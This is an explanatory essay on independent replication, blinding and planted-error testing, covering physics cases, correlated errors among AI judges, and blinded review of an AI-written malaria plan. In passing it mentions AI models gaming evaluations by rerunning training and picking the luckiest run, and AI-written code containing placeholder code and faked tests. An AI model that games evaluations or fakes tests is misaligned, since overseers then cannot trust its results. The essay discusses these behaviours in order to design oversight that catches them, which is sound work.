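The Event Horizon Telescope links radio observatories around the world. In April 2017, seven of them, at five sites, observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. Each pair of telescopes records detail of only one size and direction, so with so few telescopes most of the detail is missing. Many different images fit such data, and a program has to choose one using settings that a person picks. Nobody had made an image of a black hole at this scale before, so there was nothing to compare the result with. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) warns of "false confidence and collective confirmation bias" in this situation.

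The collaboration therefore set up four teams. For seven weeks, the teams could not discuss their images with each other, or even which telescopes seemed to have produced bad data. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, the traditional method in radio astronomy, which builds an image from points of light. The other two used regularized maximum likelihood, in which a program searches for an image that fits the data well and also has a property such as smoothness. The teams could prepare the data and adjust the settings however they liked, and *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) describes them as working by trial and error.

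At the end, the teams uploaded their images to a website. The collaboration first calculated how similar the images were, using measures such as the correlation between their brightness patterns, and only then looked at them side by side. All four showed a ring that was brighter in the south and about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly the size of an orange on the Moon as seen from Earth. But the rings differed substantially in thickness and brightness, partly because one team had assumed that the source gave off more than twice as much radiation as the other teams had assumed. From this stage, the collaboration concluded only that a ring of that size dominates the image.

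Four matching rings could not rule out a fault in the telescopes or initial calibration, because all the teams used the same early release of the data. They also could not rule out the influence of a shared expectation, since everyone on the teams knew that theory predicts a ring. A second, non-blind stage partly addressed these problems. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019) explains that the collaboration made artificial data from four known shapes (a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs). The collaboration kept only settings that recovered these shapes accurately, so a setting that turned everything into a ring would have been rejected when it failed on the disk.

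The final image is an average of three, each from a different program. Averaging keeps what the images have in common and blurs the rest, so a reviewer who wants to know how similar they were needs to see all three.

Keeping the groups independent was harder the second time. *First Sagittarius A∗ Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) describes how the collaboration used five teams to image the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Their members already knew about problems in the data from earlier work, so they started with some shared opinions. They were also uncomfortable submitting only one image per team. The organisers sensibly let each team submit three, because a single image would not have shown how unsure the team was.

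### A repeat that used the same clock

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos had travelled 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust, from CERN near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In November, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos had arrived 57.8 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, based on 15,223 neutrinos. That was 6.2 times the estimated uncertainty, which made a chance fluctuation extremely unlikely.

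A more plausible explanation was a mistake in the statistics. CERN made the neutrinos with proton pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, about 180 times as long as the effect. Nobody could tell which part of a pulse a given neutrino came from, so the physicists had to match the overall shape of the pulses to the pattern of arrivals. A second way of matching them gave a similar answer, 54.5 nanoseconds. CERN then ran the experiment again for two weeks with pulses only about three nanoseconds long, so the physicists could time each neutrino separately. Twenty neutrinos were enough, and they arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average.

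As intended, the rerun largely excluded errors in the matching, as Adam and colleagues wrote. But it relied on the same time signal as the original. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried this signal from GPS to the detector's clock underground, and a bad connection delayed it by about 73 nanoseconds. The clock was therefore late, which made the neutrinos look early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly too fast, partly offset this error. In the final version of the paper, with both faults corrected, the 57.8 nanoseconds shrank to 6.5, less than the statistical uncertainty of 7.4. The short pulses now gave an arrival 1.9 nanoseconds late, also well within the uncertainty.

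OPERA had also asked outsiders to check its timing. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the time link between CERN and Gran Sasso in 2008, and its German counterpart checked it in 2011 and found a difference of only 2.3 nanoseconds. However, that link ended before the fibre, for which the physicists relied on measurements from 2006 and 2007.

Data from LVD, a detector with separate timing, later showed when the fault began. LVD stands about 160 metres from OPERA, and some muons from cosmic rays cross both detectors. The difference between the times they recorded for these muons changed abruptly by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and changed back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the fibre properly. Most of these records existed before the announcement, so the two groups could have found the fault by comparing them.

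Before paying for a repeat, an organiser should therefore list everything it would share with the original. For the short-pulse run, that list would have included the fibre. Somebody might still have dismissed the fibre as unimportant, but they would have had to do so openly.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

OPERA's repeat failed because of shared equipment. Separate groups can also make the same mistake when they share nothing except the problem. Software engineers encountered this when they had several teams each write the same program to make critical systems safer. In this method, called N-version programming, the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. It only works well if the versions fail on different inputs.

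Knight and Leveson reported the classic test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

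Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs as many as eight failed together. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, that would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Working separately stops people from copying each other's errors, but they can still make the same errors on the hard parts.

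The programmers were students, and later studies with other people found much lower error rates. The shared specification may also have led some of them to make the same mistakes, although Knight and Leveson had clarified it after an earlier trial exposed ambiguities. Two reviewers working from a claim map may likewise misread a badly worded claim in the same way. Before starting, each reviewer can write down what the claim means and what would make it false, and the organiser can compare their answers.

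### How far competent groups differ

Separate groups can also reach different answers without anyone making an obvious mistake. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues showed this in 2020 with brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that 70 teams received the same scans and tested the same nine hypotheses, each a yes-or-no question about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to a certain feature of the task.

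No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis 84% of teams answered yes, and for three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes, so a reader of only one team's report could easily have got the minority answer. But many teams that gave opposite answers had produced similar intermediate maps of brain activity. Much of the disagreement arose at the end, when each team decided whether the activity it saw was strong enough to count.

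Groups repeating the same work have reason to compare intermediate results as well as verdicts. When two groups disagree, either at least one of them is wrong or they have answered different questions. The organiser can rule out the second by asking both to restate the claim in their own words. Once each group has recorded its result, the two go through their work together and look for the first step at which their figures differ. For the four images of M87, one such step was the assumption about how much radiation the source gave off.

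Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, trace part of the variation in such studies to three common pitfalls and suggest how to avoid them. Other differences are due to chance, especially when each group collects its own small data set. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, several teams repeated an experiment on perception, and the strongest and weakest results were so far apart that single teams might have reached opposite conclusions. Comparing these extremes exaggerates the spread, as acknowledged in the paper, but a repeat with a handful of subjects may still be too small to contradict an earlier result.

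If the groups disagree and neither can find a mistake in the other's work, the claim depends on a choice that the evidence does not settle. The organiser should add that choice to the map as a separate claim. Suppose two statisticians disagree about whether the malaria trial is large enough because they made different assumptions about how many families will drop out. A third opinion would create a majority but provide no evidence about the dropout rate. The organiser would do better to look up the rate in earlier trials, or to ask for a trial large enough under both assumptions.

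### A second AI model as the repeat

AI models can now repeat almost any piece of work cheaply, so an organiser might want five of them to check every claim. In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs in three programming languages. Shape of Code reports how often two or more programs in the same language failed on the same input. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 6 such cases in a million for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual counts were 426, 424 and 424. These are so similar that the same few hundred inputs may have caused the failures in all three languages, though the totals alone cannot show this.

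Models also share wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. On a harder set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. A test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

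Better models resemble each other more. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for models from the same company or with the same basic design. In the same year, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the simplest form of the measure gives them a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a version that also takes into account which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even though they compared only models from different developers.

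More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The formula for two reviewers gives nearly the same ratio. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases when their errors are unrelated, and in about 4.8% when the correlation is 0.56.

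Using a second model from a different company hardly helped. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

It is unclear why the models' errors are correlated. One plausible reason is that models learn from much of the same text. Another is that some questions are hard for all of them, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models had found each case, the correlation among the leading models barely changed. They also tested whether a common type of preference training makes errors more alike, but it slightly reduced the correlation in three small models.

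Adding more models soon stops helping. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their combined verdict carries about as much information as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) judges with uncorrelated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, making them equivalent to about 2.2 such judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges with uncorrelated errors would have been right in over 99.9% of such cases. In the Colombian test, a vote among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

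These tests may exaggerate how strongly judges' errors are correlated. A well-written wrong option can mislead any reader, and when there are only two options, two judges who are both wrong must have chosen the same one. In Kohli's test, models had to decide how one sentence relates to another, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed. A reviewer of a malaria plan has to find errors that nobody has listed as options, and the correlation there could be higher or lower.

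We might also expect worse because an AI system wrote the plan. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for how accurate those models were. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model above a Llama model that knew more. This is probably because a judge that believes a false claim will mark it as correct, so it is most likely to miss the same errors that a similar model missed while writing the plan. In the Bun port, copies of the model that wrote the code also reviewed it. They found many bugs, but approval from two copies was probably little better evidence that a line was correct than approval from one.

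A weaker model can therefore be the better choice for a repeat. If two reviewers miss different shares of the errors, m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss one is

m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose an organiser could use only AI reviewers on the malaria plan, and the first one misses 20% of the errors. Adding a second that also misses 20%, and has a correlation of 0.56 with the first, gives about a 46% chance of a clean plan. The chance rises to about 57% if the second reviewer instead misses 40% but has a correlation of only 0.07. The weaker model would also raise more false alarms, which take up specialists' time. The advantage disappears if the second model is too weak. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a vote that added five small models to six leading ones was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

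How the organiser sets up the repeat probably also matters. A second model that reads the first one's reasoning shares its data, method and framing of the question. If it instead receives only the raw measurements and the claim, and has to calculate the by-product's share of the tablet itself, it can at least expose an error in the calculation. A laboratory that makes and measures its own batch can expose an error in the measurements, which no model can do by rereading them.

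## Hiding the answer from the people who check

A chemist who recalculates the tablet's purity usually knows what the answer should be, because the malaria plan requires the tablet to contain less than 0.1% of the by-product. They will look for a mistake if they get 0.3%, but will probably move on to the next claim if they get 0.08%.

This habit biases the results even when every correction the chemist makes is right. Suppose 40 calculations each contain one error, which makes the result look right in 20 and wrong in the other 20. The chemist checks each right-looking calculation once and each wrong-looking one three times, with a 50% chance of finding the error on each pass. About ten errors survive in the first group and two or three in the second. So about 80% of the surviving errors support the answer the chemist expected, up from half at the start.

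Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field. Their classic suspected case is four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s, which agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. A later review suggested that an investigator looks for errors and "continues to search until he gets a result close to the accepted value".

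Klein and Roodman also compared dozens of measurements of four other quantities with the average published before each one and with the modern value. The measurements tended to lie closer to the earlier average. Klein and Roodman point out that this doesn't prove bias, because successive experiments may have used the same flawed technique.

The remedy is to keep the answer from the people doing the analysis until they have finished. In 1932 Frank Dunnington, who was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, asked his machinist to build one angle of the apparatus close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Without knowing the exact angle, Dunnington could do everything except calculate the result.

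### Ways to hide a result

A *hidden signal region* suits searches for rare events. The physicists know roughly where the event would appear in their data, so they hide that region and choose their selection rules using the data around it. The E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory did this around 1990, when it looked for a decay that standard theory forbids. The physicists opened the region last and found it empty. If they had seen inside earlier, they could have kept or removed single events by adjusting a rule, and nearly every event has something odd about it that would justify either choice.

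Small biases in the rules for selecting events add up. In Klein and Roodman's example, ten rules each let through 1% too many of the events in the region of interest, and together they turn 2,500 ordinary events into an excess of about three standard deviations, which looks like the beginning of a discovery. Hiding the region prevents this, but only if the physicists know where to look and can estimate from neighbouring data how many ordinary events will fall inside it.

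A *hidden offset* suits experiments that measure one number precisely. A computer adds a secret constant to the result, and the physicists do the whole analysis on the shifted result. They can see how much a correction changes it, but they don't know how far the true result is from the value they expect. The KTeV experiment, which studied a slight difference between matter and antimatter, also had the computer secretly choose whether to flip the result's sign, so the physicists couldn't tell whether a correction had raised or lowered the true result. They had to remove the sign flip early to work out their uncertainties, but they kept the offset until a week before the announcement.

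Physicists can hide a count by secretly adding or removing events. Adding an offset to the total wouldn't work, because anyone could count the events again. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which was counting neutrinos from the Sun, mixed in an unknown number of neutrons that looked like its signal and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. Shortly before publication, the physicists undid both changes, and the result agreed well with their earlier measurement. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, has used secret false signals for a different purpose, to test whether its scientists find them.

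Outside physics, scrambling the labels is often enough. *Using Blind Analysis for Software Engineering Experiments* (Sigweni and Shepperd, 2015) compared four ways of predicting how much work a software project will take, including a new one that Sigweni had proposed. Sigweni ran them on 405 Finnish projects and gave Shepperd the prediction errors under neutral names. Shepperd decided to compare medians and found no significant difference between the new method and its closest rival. The two then compared averages that ignore the highest and lowest 20% of values, which is also defensible, and found the new method significantly better. An analyst who knew which method was new would have had a motive to choose that average.

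### The muon experiment at Fermilab

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab used two layers of hidden offsets. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength, expressed as a number called g, is slightly more than 2. The excess over 2 depends on every kind of particle that exists, including undiscovered ones. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found an excess about 2.4 parts per million larger than theory predicted. The Fermilab experiment was meant to test whether that gap was real, so everyone involved knew which result would be exciting.

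The physicists send muons around a ring-shaped magnet and measure two frequencies. One is the rate at which the muons' magnetic axes turn relative to their direction of travel, and the other gives the strength of the magnetic field. They calculate the excess from the ratio of the two. *Muon g-2*, a review of theory and experiment, reports that at Brookhaven separate groups analysed the two frequencies, each with a secret offset, and that no one was allowed to know both offsets.

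One layer of blinding at Fermilab was in the hardware. The clock that times the detectors should tick 40 million times a second, but people outside the collaboration set it to a secret rate, which was between 39.997 and 39.999 million in the last three years of data. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) describes how Fermilab scientists who did not work on the experiment checked the locked clock every week.

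Software provided the other layer. Albahri, Anastasi and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon*, explain that each analysis group chose a phrase, which a program converted into a random offset ΔR of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. The group never saw ΔR. It saw only the number R in

ω = ω₀ × [1 − (R − ΔR) × 10⁻⁶]

where ω is the turning rate and ω₀ a fixed reference frequency. The same phrase always produced the same offset, so a group could rerun its analysis and see that a correction had moved R by, say, 0.1. But the range of possible offsets was 20 times as wide as the gap in question, so R gave no useful hint of whether the result was near Brookhaven's value or near the prediction. The groups could still see the direction of each change, which a secret sign flip would have hidden.

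Separate offsets also kept the groups from steering their results towards one another's. The first round of data, from 2018, produced eleven determinations of the turning rate. Once each group had finished its cross-checks and estimated its uncertainties, they all switched to a common offset so that they could compare results and look into any disagreement while the true value was still hidden. Ten of the eleven averages lay within about 0.3 parts per million of each other. The other, from a less precise method, was about half a part per million away, well within its own uncertainty. The collaboration removed the common offset and the clock's offset only after it had decided to publish. For the second round, members met in Liverpool in July 2023, found no outstanding questions and agreed unanimously to unblind, according to *New results from the Muon g-2 Experiment* (2023).

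*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) uses all six years of data and gives (g − 2)/2 as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion.

### Errors found after unblinding

Physicists who blind an analysis commit in advance to publishing whatever result appears when they remove the blinding. But Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. They say physicists should correct the error and state in the paper which steps came after unblinding.

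In one theoretical calculation of the muon's magnetism, two or more groups worked with results multiplied by hidden factors. At the end, a script removed the factors and put the final numbers straight into the manuscript. Peer reviewers then raised concerns. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024) lists four changes made after this unblinding and discloses their effect, 0.14%, so readers can judge whether the changes seem chosen to favor a particular result.

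The Fermilab physicists had to apply the rule to results they had already published. While analysing the last round of data, they found three faults in their earlier analyses, including a sign error in part of a correction. Together, the faults shifted the second result by 98 parts per billion, nearly half its total uncertainty. Aguillard and colleagues report that the collaboration finalised the corrections before unblinding the last round, so nobody could have chosen them to make the old and new results agree. But the sign error had gone unnoticed in a blind analysis, because blinding only hides the answer and doesn't prevent mistakes in the rest of the work.

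Blinding the experiment also could not prevent the theoretical prediction from changing. *Status and prospects of Muon g-2 experiment* (2025) reports that the gap between the measurement and the theorists' 2020 consensus value grew to more than five standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery. In 2025 the same community of theorists raised its prediction by about 1.9 parts per million, 15 times the experiment's final uncertainty, and the gap nearly disappeared. The older prediction relied on measurements of colliding electrons and positrons, which newer measurements contradict. The new one relies on large computer calculations, and physicists have not yet explained why the two approaches disagree.

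On a claim map, the claim that undiscovered particles affect the muon would depend on both the measurement and the prediction. The experimenters had blinded the measurement thoroughly. Theorists have begun to blind their predictions too, and *Muon g-2* (2024) sets out a scheme for those that use collision data.

### Blinding the review of an AI system's work

When an AI system has already written the malaria plan, the organiser can withhold the plan's answers until the reviewers have committed themselves:

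| Claim in the malaria plan | What the organiser withholds | What the reviewer records first |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet contains less than 0.1% of the by-product | The true scale of the measurements | The method, and the result on the altered scale |
| The daily amount of by-product is harmless to a ten-kilogram child | The figure of 0.2 milligrams | The highest amount they would accept, and the evidence for it |
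| The trial is large enough | The figure of 3,000 children | The rarest side effect the trial must reveal, and the number of children this takes |
| The price covers the cost | The plan's cost estimate | A range for the cost of one tablet |

The first row uses a hidden factor. Suppose the organiser draws a number between 0.5 and 2, gets 1.4, and multiplies all the by-product readings by it. The chemist calculates a share of 0.13%. The true share could be anything from 0.065% to 0.26%, so the chemist can't tell whether it is above or below the 0.1% limit, and the limit gives the chemist no reason to stop looking for mistakes or to keep looking. Once the chemist has settled on a final method, the organiser reveals the factor, and the true share turns out to be 0.093%. If a second chemist repeats the work, each can start with a different factor and then switch to a common one to compare results,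 as the muon groups did.

When the answer is a program rather than a number, a reviewer can write acceptance tests before reading the code, which stops them from testing only what the code happens to do. Bun's test suite had this advantage because it existed before Claude wrote any of the Rust code.

The organiser also has to keep the hidden answers secret. In one recent experiment, a computer encrypted the secret offset, and the physicists deposited it with someone outside the collaboration (*Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC*, 2025). An organiser can do the same with the AI system's figures. Reviewers must also agree not to question the model that wrote the plan, since it would probably give them the hidden answer. AI reviewers need stricter limits, because an agent with access to the project's files may open the plan. As in any independent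 repeat, reviewers should not see each other's verdicts until all of them have recorded one.

It is harder to decide whether reviewers should know that an AI system is the author. The researchers who graded the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew. To rule out bias, an organiser can put the AI system's claims into a standard format and mix them with claims from human specialists, though a whole plan is probably too long to disguise this way. But reviewers search better when they know that a model wrote the work. In a program, for example, they will look for placeholder code and faked tests. So it makes sense to collect a first verdict without naming the author, then name the author and ask for a second search.

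In physics, it is the people producing the result who work blind, and an organiser can sometimes arrange this for the AI system too. Klein and Roodman describe experiments in which physicists developed their whole analysis on a small part of the data and then applied it unchanged to the rest. The models in Owen and Bye's study repeated training runs and picked the luckiest. An organiser can remove most of the benefit of this by scoring the chosen run on test questions the model has never seen.

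### When experts see the AI's answer first

Recchia and colleagues' participants, who drifted towards the AI system's answer even when it was wrong, were laypeople, but specialists are vulnerable too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, but it's hard to believe that very experienced ones would have misread more than half of those images on their own.

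Physicians working with a language model showed a smaller effect. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%.

Neither experiment varied the order. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues did so in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to record a provisional reading before they saw the AI system's. Committing first seems to make people more independent but also more stubborn. Those who did so agreed with the AI system less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

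In a larger trial, Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Those who saw the AI system's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI system's scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The AI system alone scored 90%.

If the aim is the best diagnosis, these results give little reason to hide the AI's answer. But someone organising a check wants to find the cases where the AI system is wrong. Suppose an AI system is right on 90% of questions and an expert on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. In every 100 questions, the AI system will get 10 wrong, and the expert will get an average of 7.5 of those right. If the expert answers first, these will all appear as disagreements for a third person to examine, along with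 22 or 23 questions on which the AI system was right. An expert who reads the AI's answer first and adopts it leaves no disagreement to examine. Real errors are partly related, so a real list of disagreements would include fewer than three quarters of the AI system's errors.

### Objections to blinding

Robert MacCoun, a social psychologist, and Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel-winning physicist, argued in *Nature* in 2015 that many more sciences should adopt blind analysis. They argued that blinding need not stifle creativity, because researchers can still explore the data for unexpected discoveries after unblinding, provided they label those analyses "post-blind". In a 2015 interview with Stanford News, MacCoun also favoured leaving blinding optional, as long as researchers declare whether they used it. Readers can then decide how much to trust an analysis done without blinding. A sign-off can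 likewise state, for each critical claim, whether the check was blind.

Another worry is that blinding delays the work. Klein and Roodman answer that in the experiments they reviewed, it did so only because people checked more carefully before unblinding. An organiser with two weeks may still have to reserve blinding for the claims that most others depend on.

Researchers could also avoid bias through preregistration, which means fixing the analysis plan before they see any data. Blinding is more flexible, because analysts can adapt the plan after looking at the altered data. But Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding takes at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to analyse them.

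Blinding does not protect against an error that every group shares. OPERA's physicists analysed their neutrino data blind, using deliberately outdated timing values, but their result was still wrong because of the badly connected fibre. Checkers also cannot judge many claims without seeing the answer. Klein and Roodman note that none of their techniques works when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time, and reading a proof or a safety argument is similar. Katz could not have checked his section of Wiles's manuscript without reading what Wiles had written. On the malaria plan, the toxicologist eventually has to read the AI system's reasons for dismissing the other by-products.

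The most serious objection to hiding the answer is that surprise is useful, since physicists normally ask whether an answer makes sense and often find mistakes that way. Klein and Roodman pass on an anecdote from the physicist Burton Richter, who was searching for a rare decay. He concentrated on reducing the background because an earlier experiment had seemed to set a very low limit on the signal. Another laboratory then found a signal about a hundred times larger than that limit, which Richter could have seen in his own data on the first day. Reviewers who each work on one concealed figure could similarly spend a week on a plan whose price is obviously absurd. At least one person who will not be judging the claims should therefore read the whole plan at the start, with nothing concealed.

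Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the one they are checking can still be surprised, and more reliably. Someone who has written "about 10,000 children" will notice a plan for 3,000. The bias comes from rechecking only the surprising results. Whenever a reviewer reopens a claim because its answer looks wrong, the organiser can randomly pick a claim whose answer looked right and have someone check it just as thoroughly.

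## Measuring what the reviewers missed

Most of the calculations about the malaria plan so far have assumed that reviewers find 80% of the errors. In practice, the organiser doesn't know what share they find, and a short list of faults can mean either a good plan or a careless review. To find out which, the organiser can plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find, compare the lists of reviewers who worked separately, or have someone re-check a random sample of claims in depth. The examples below count faults of every severity, including wrong citations and misprinted figures that would not make the plan fail, so they involve more faults than the six expected among the 120 critical claims.

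### Planted errors

The organiser inserts 20 errors into a copy of the plan and keeps a sealed list of them. The reviewers know that the copy may contain planted errors, but not how many or where. Suppose they find 15 of the 20, a detection rate of 75%, and also nine real faults. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, those nine are about 75% of the total:

real faults in the plan ≈ real faults found ÷ detection rate = 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12

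So about three real faults remain. The reviewers' corrections then go into the original plan, which never contained the planted errors.

Twenty planted errors measure the detection rate only roughly. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total between 10 and 18 faults, so anywhere from one to nine could remain. Even that range is too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in which real faults the reviewers noticed. With 100 planted errors and 75 found, the interval would shrink to about 65–83%, but the reviewers would spend much of their time on invented mistakes. It takes less effort to plant a few errors in each of several plans that the same people review, and to pool the results.

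Software engineers have known the main weakness of this method for decades. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method to Mills in 1972 and reports a later objection by Musa and colleagues that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewers find 75% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, the nine real faults they found are half of 18, and nine remain instead of the three that the method estimates.

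### The Big Dog

In 2010, physicists at LIGO and its European partner Virgo planted a false signal to test their whole procedure for announcing a discovery. LIGO has two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, and Virgo has one in Italy. They look for gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. Nobody had yet detected such a wave directly at the time of the test.

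The two collaborations had agreed that a small team could secretly add a few false signals to the data, or none. LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein write in Nautilus that the team had about five people and that even many of the top managers did not know what it did. The team added a signal by nudging the detectors' mirrors, so it passed through the instruments as a real one would. The detectors recorded these nudges in data channels that everyone else promised not to open. Katsavounidis (2021) explains in *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”* that if the team had added nothing, the finished paper would go to a journal as it stood.

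In the early hours of 16 September 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner. The data showed a "chirp", the rising tone that physicists expect when two black holes or neutron stars (the very dense remnants of dead stars) spiral together. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog. Nine people discussed it by phone for half an hour and then pointed robotic telescopes at that part of the sky, but found nothing unusual.

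They spent the next six months trying to explain it away. Noise that looks like a chirp can appear in two detectors at once by chance. To find out how often, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time by more than a gravitational wave takes to travel between the sites. After that, a real wave can't appear in both detectors at once, so any match is an accident. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, report that 100 shifts could show only that accidental matches this loud occur less than once in 23 years. The analysts then applied every possible multiple of a five-second shift to four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. They found five accidental matches at least as loud as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, any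 of which could have raised a false alarm, they multiplied the rate by six, which gave about one false alarm in 7,000 years. The chance of a false alarm in the usable data, which covered roughly half a year, was about 7 in 100,000.

All five matches paired the Big Dog's own trace at Hanford with noise at Livingston. Without those few seconds of data, no match was as loud. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, calls such matches "little dogs". He sees no right answer on whether to count them, and suggests reporting the result with and without them.

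The physicists also ruled out earthquakes, storms and every instrument fault they could think of. They wrote a paper announcing evidence that they had directly detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes, and argued at length over how bold its title should be. On 14 March 2011, about 300 of them met in Arcadia, California, with another 100 joining by video. An internal committee had already reviewed the work, and the physicists voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. Then Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened the envelope he had been carrying for months and revealed that the Big Dog was a planted signal.

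The envelope's contents also differed from the paper on two points. The team had simulated a neutron star and a black hole instead of two black holes, and had not placed them near Canis Major. According to LIGO's own account, the physicists knew why within hours. The injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error in the signal for one detector. The analysts had correctly described the signal they received, and they got the intended answers once they allowed for both mistakes. An organiser who plants errors can make similar mistakes, such as planting an "error" that is actually true, so a second person should check the list before the review starts.

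The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the searches. *Blind Injection Studies in LVC* (端山, 2011) reports that one program missed the Big Dog because it picked out a burst of noise nine seconds earlier, and that it showed the chirp clearly only when the analysts pointed it at the right moment. The same slides describe another planted signal that imitated a pulsar. The standard programs could not detect it, and a specialised search found it only after the injection team had revealed it. The Big Dog was also the first realistic test of the programs that estimate what kind of objects produced a wave. *Big Dig*, a 2013 post by the co-chair of that part of the review, reports that the group then built a unified code library and spent years validating it.

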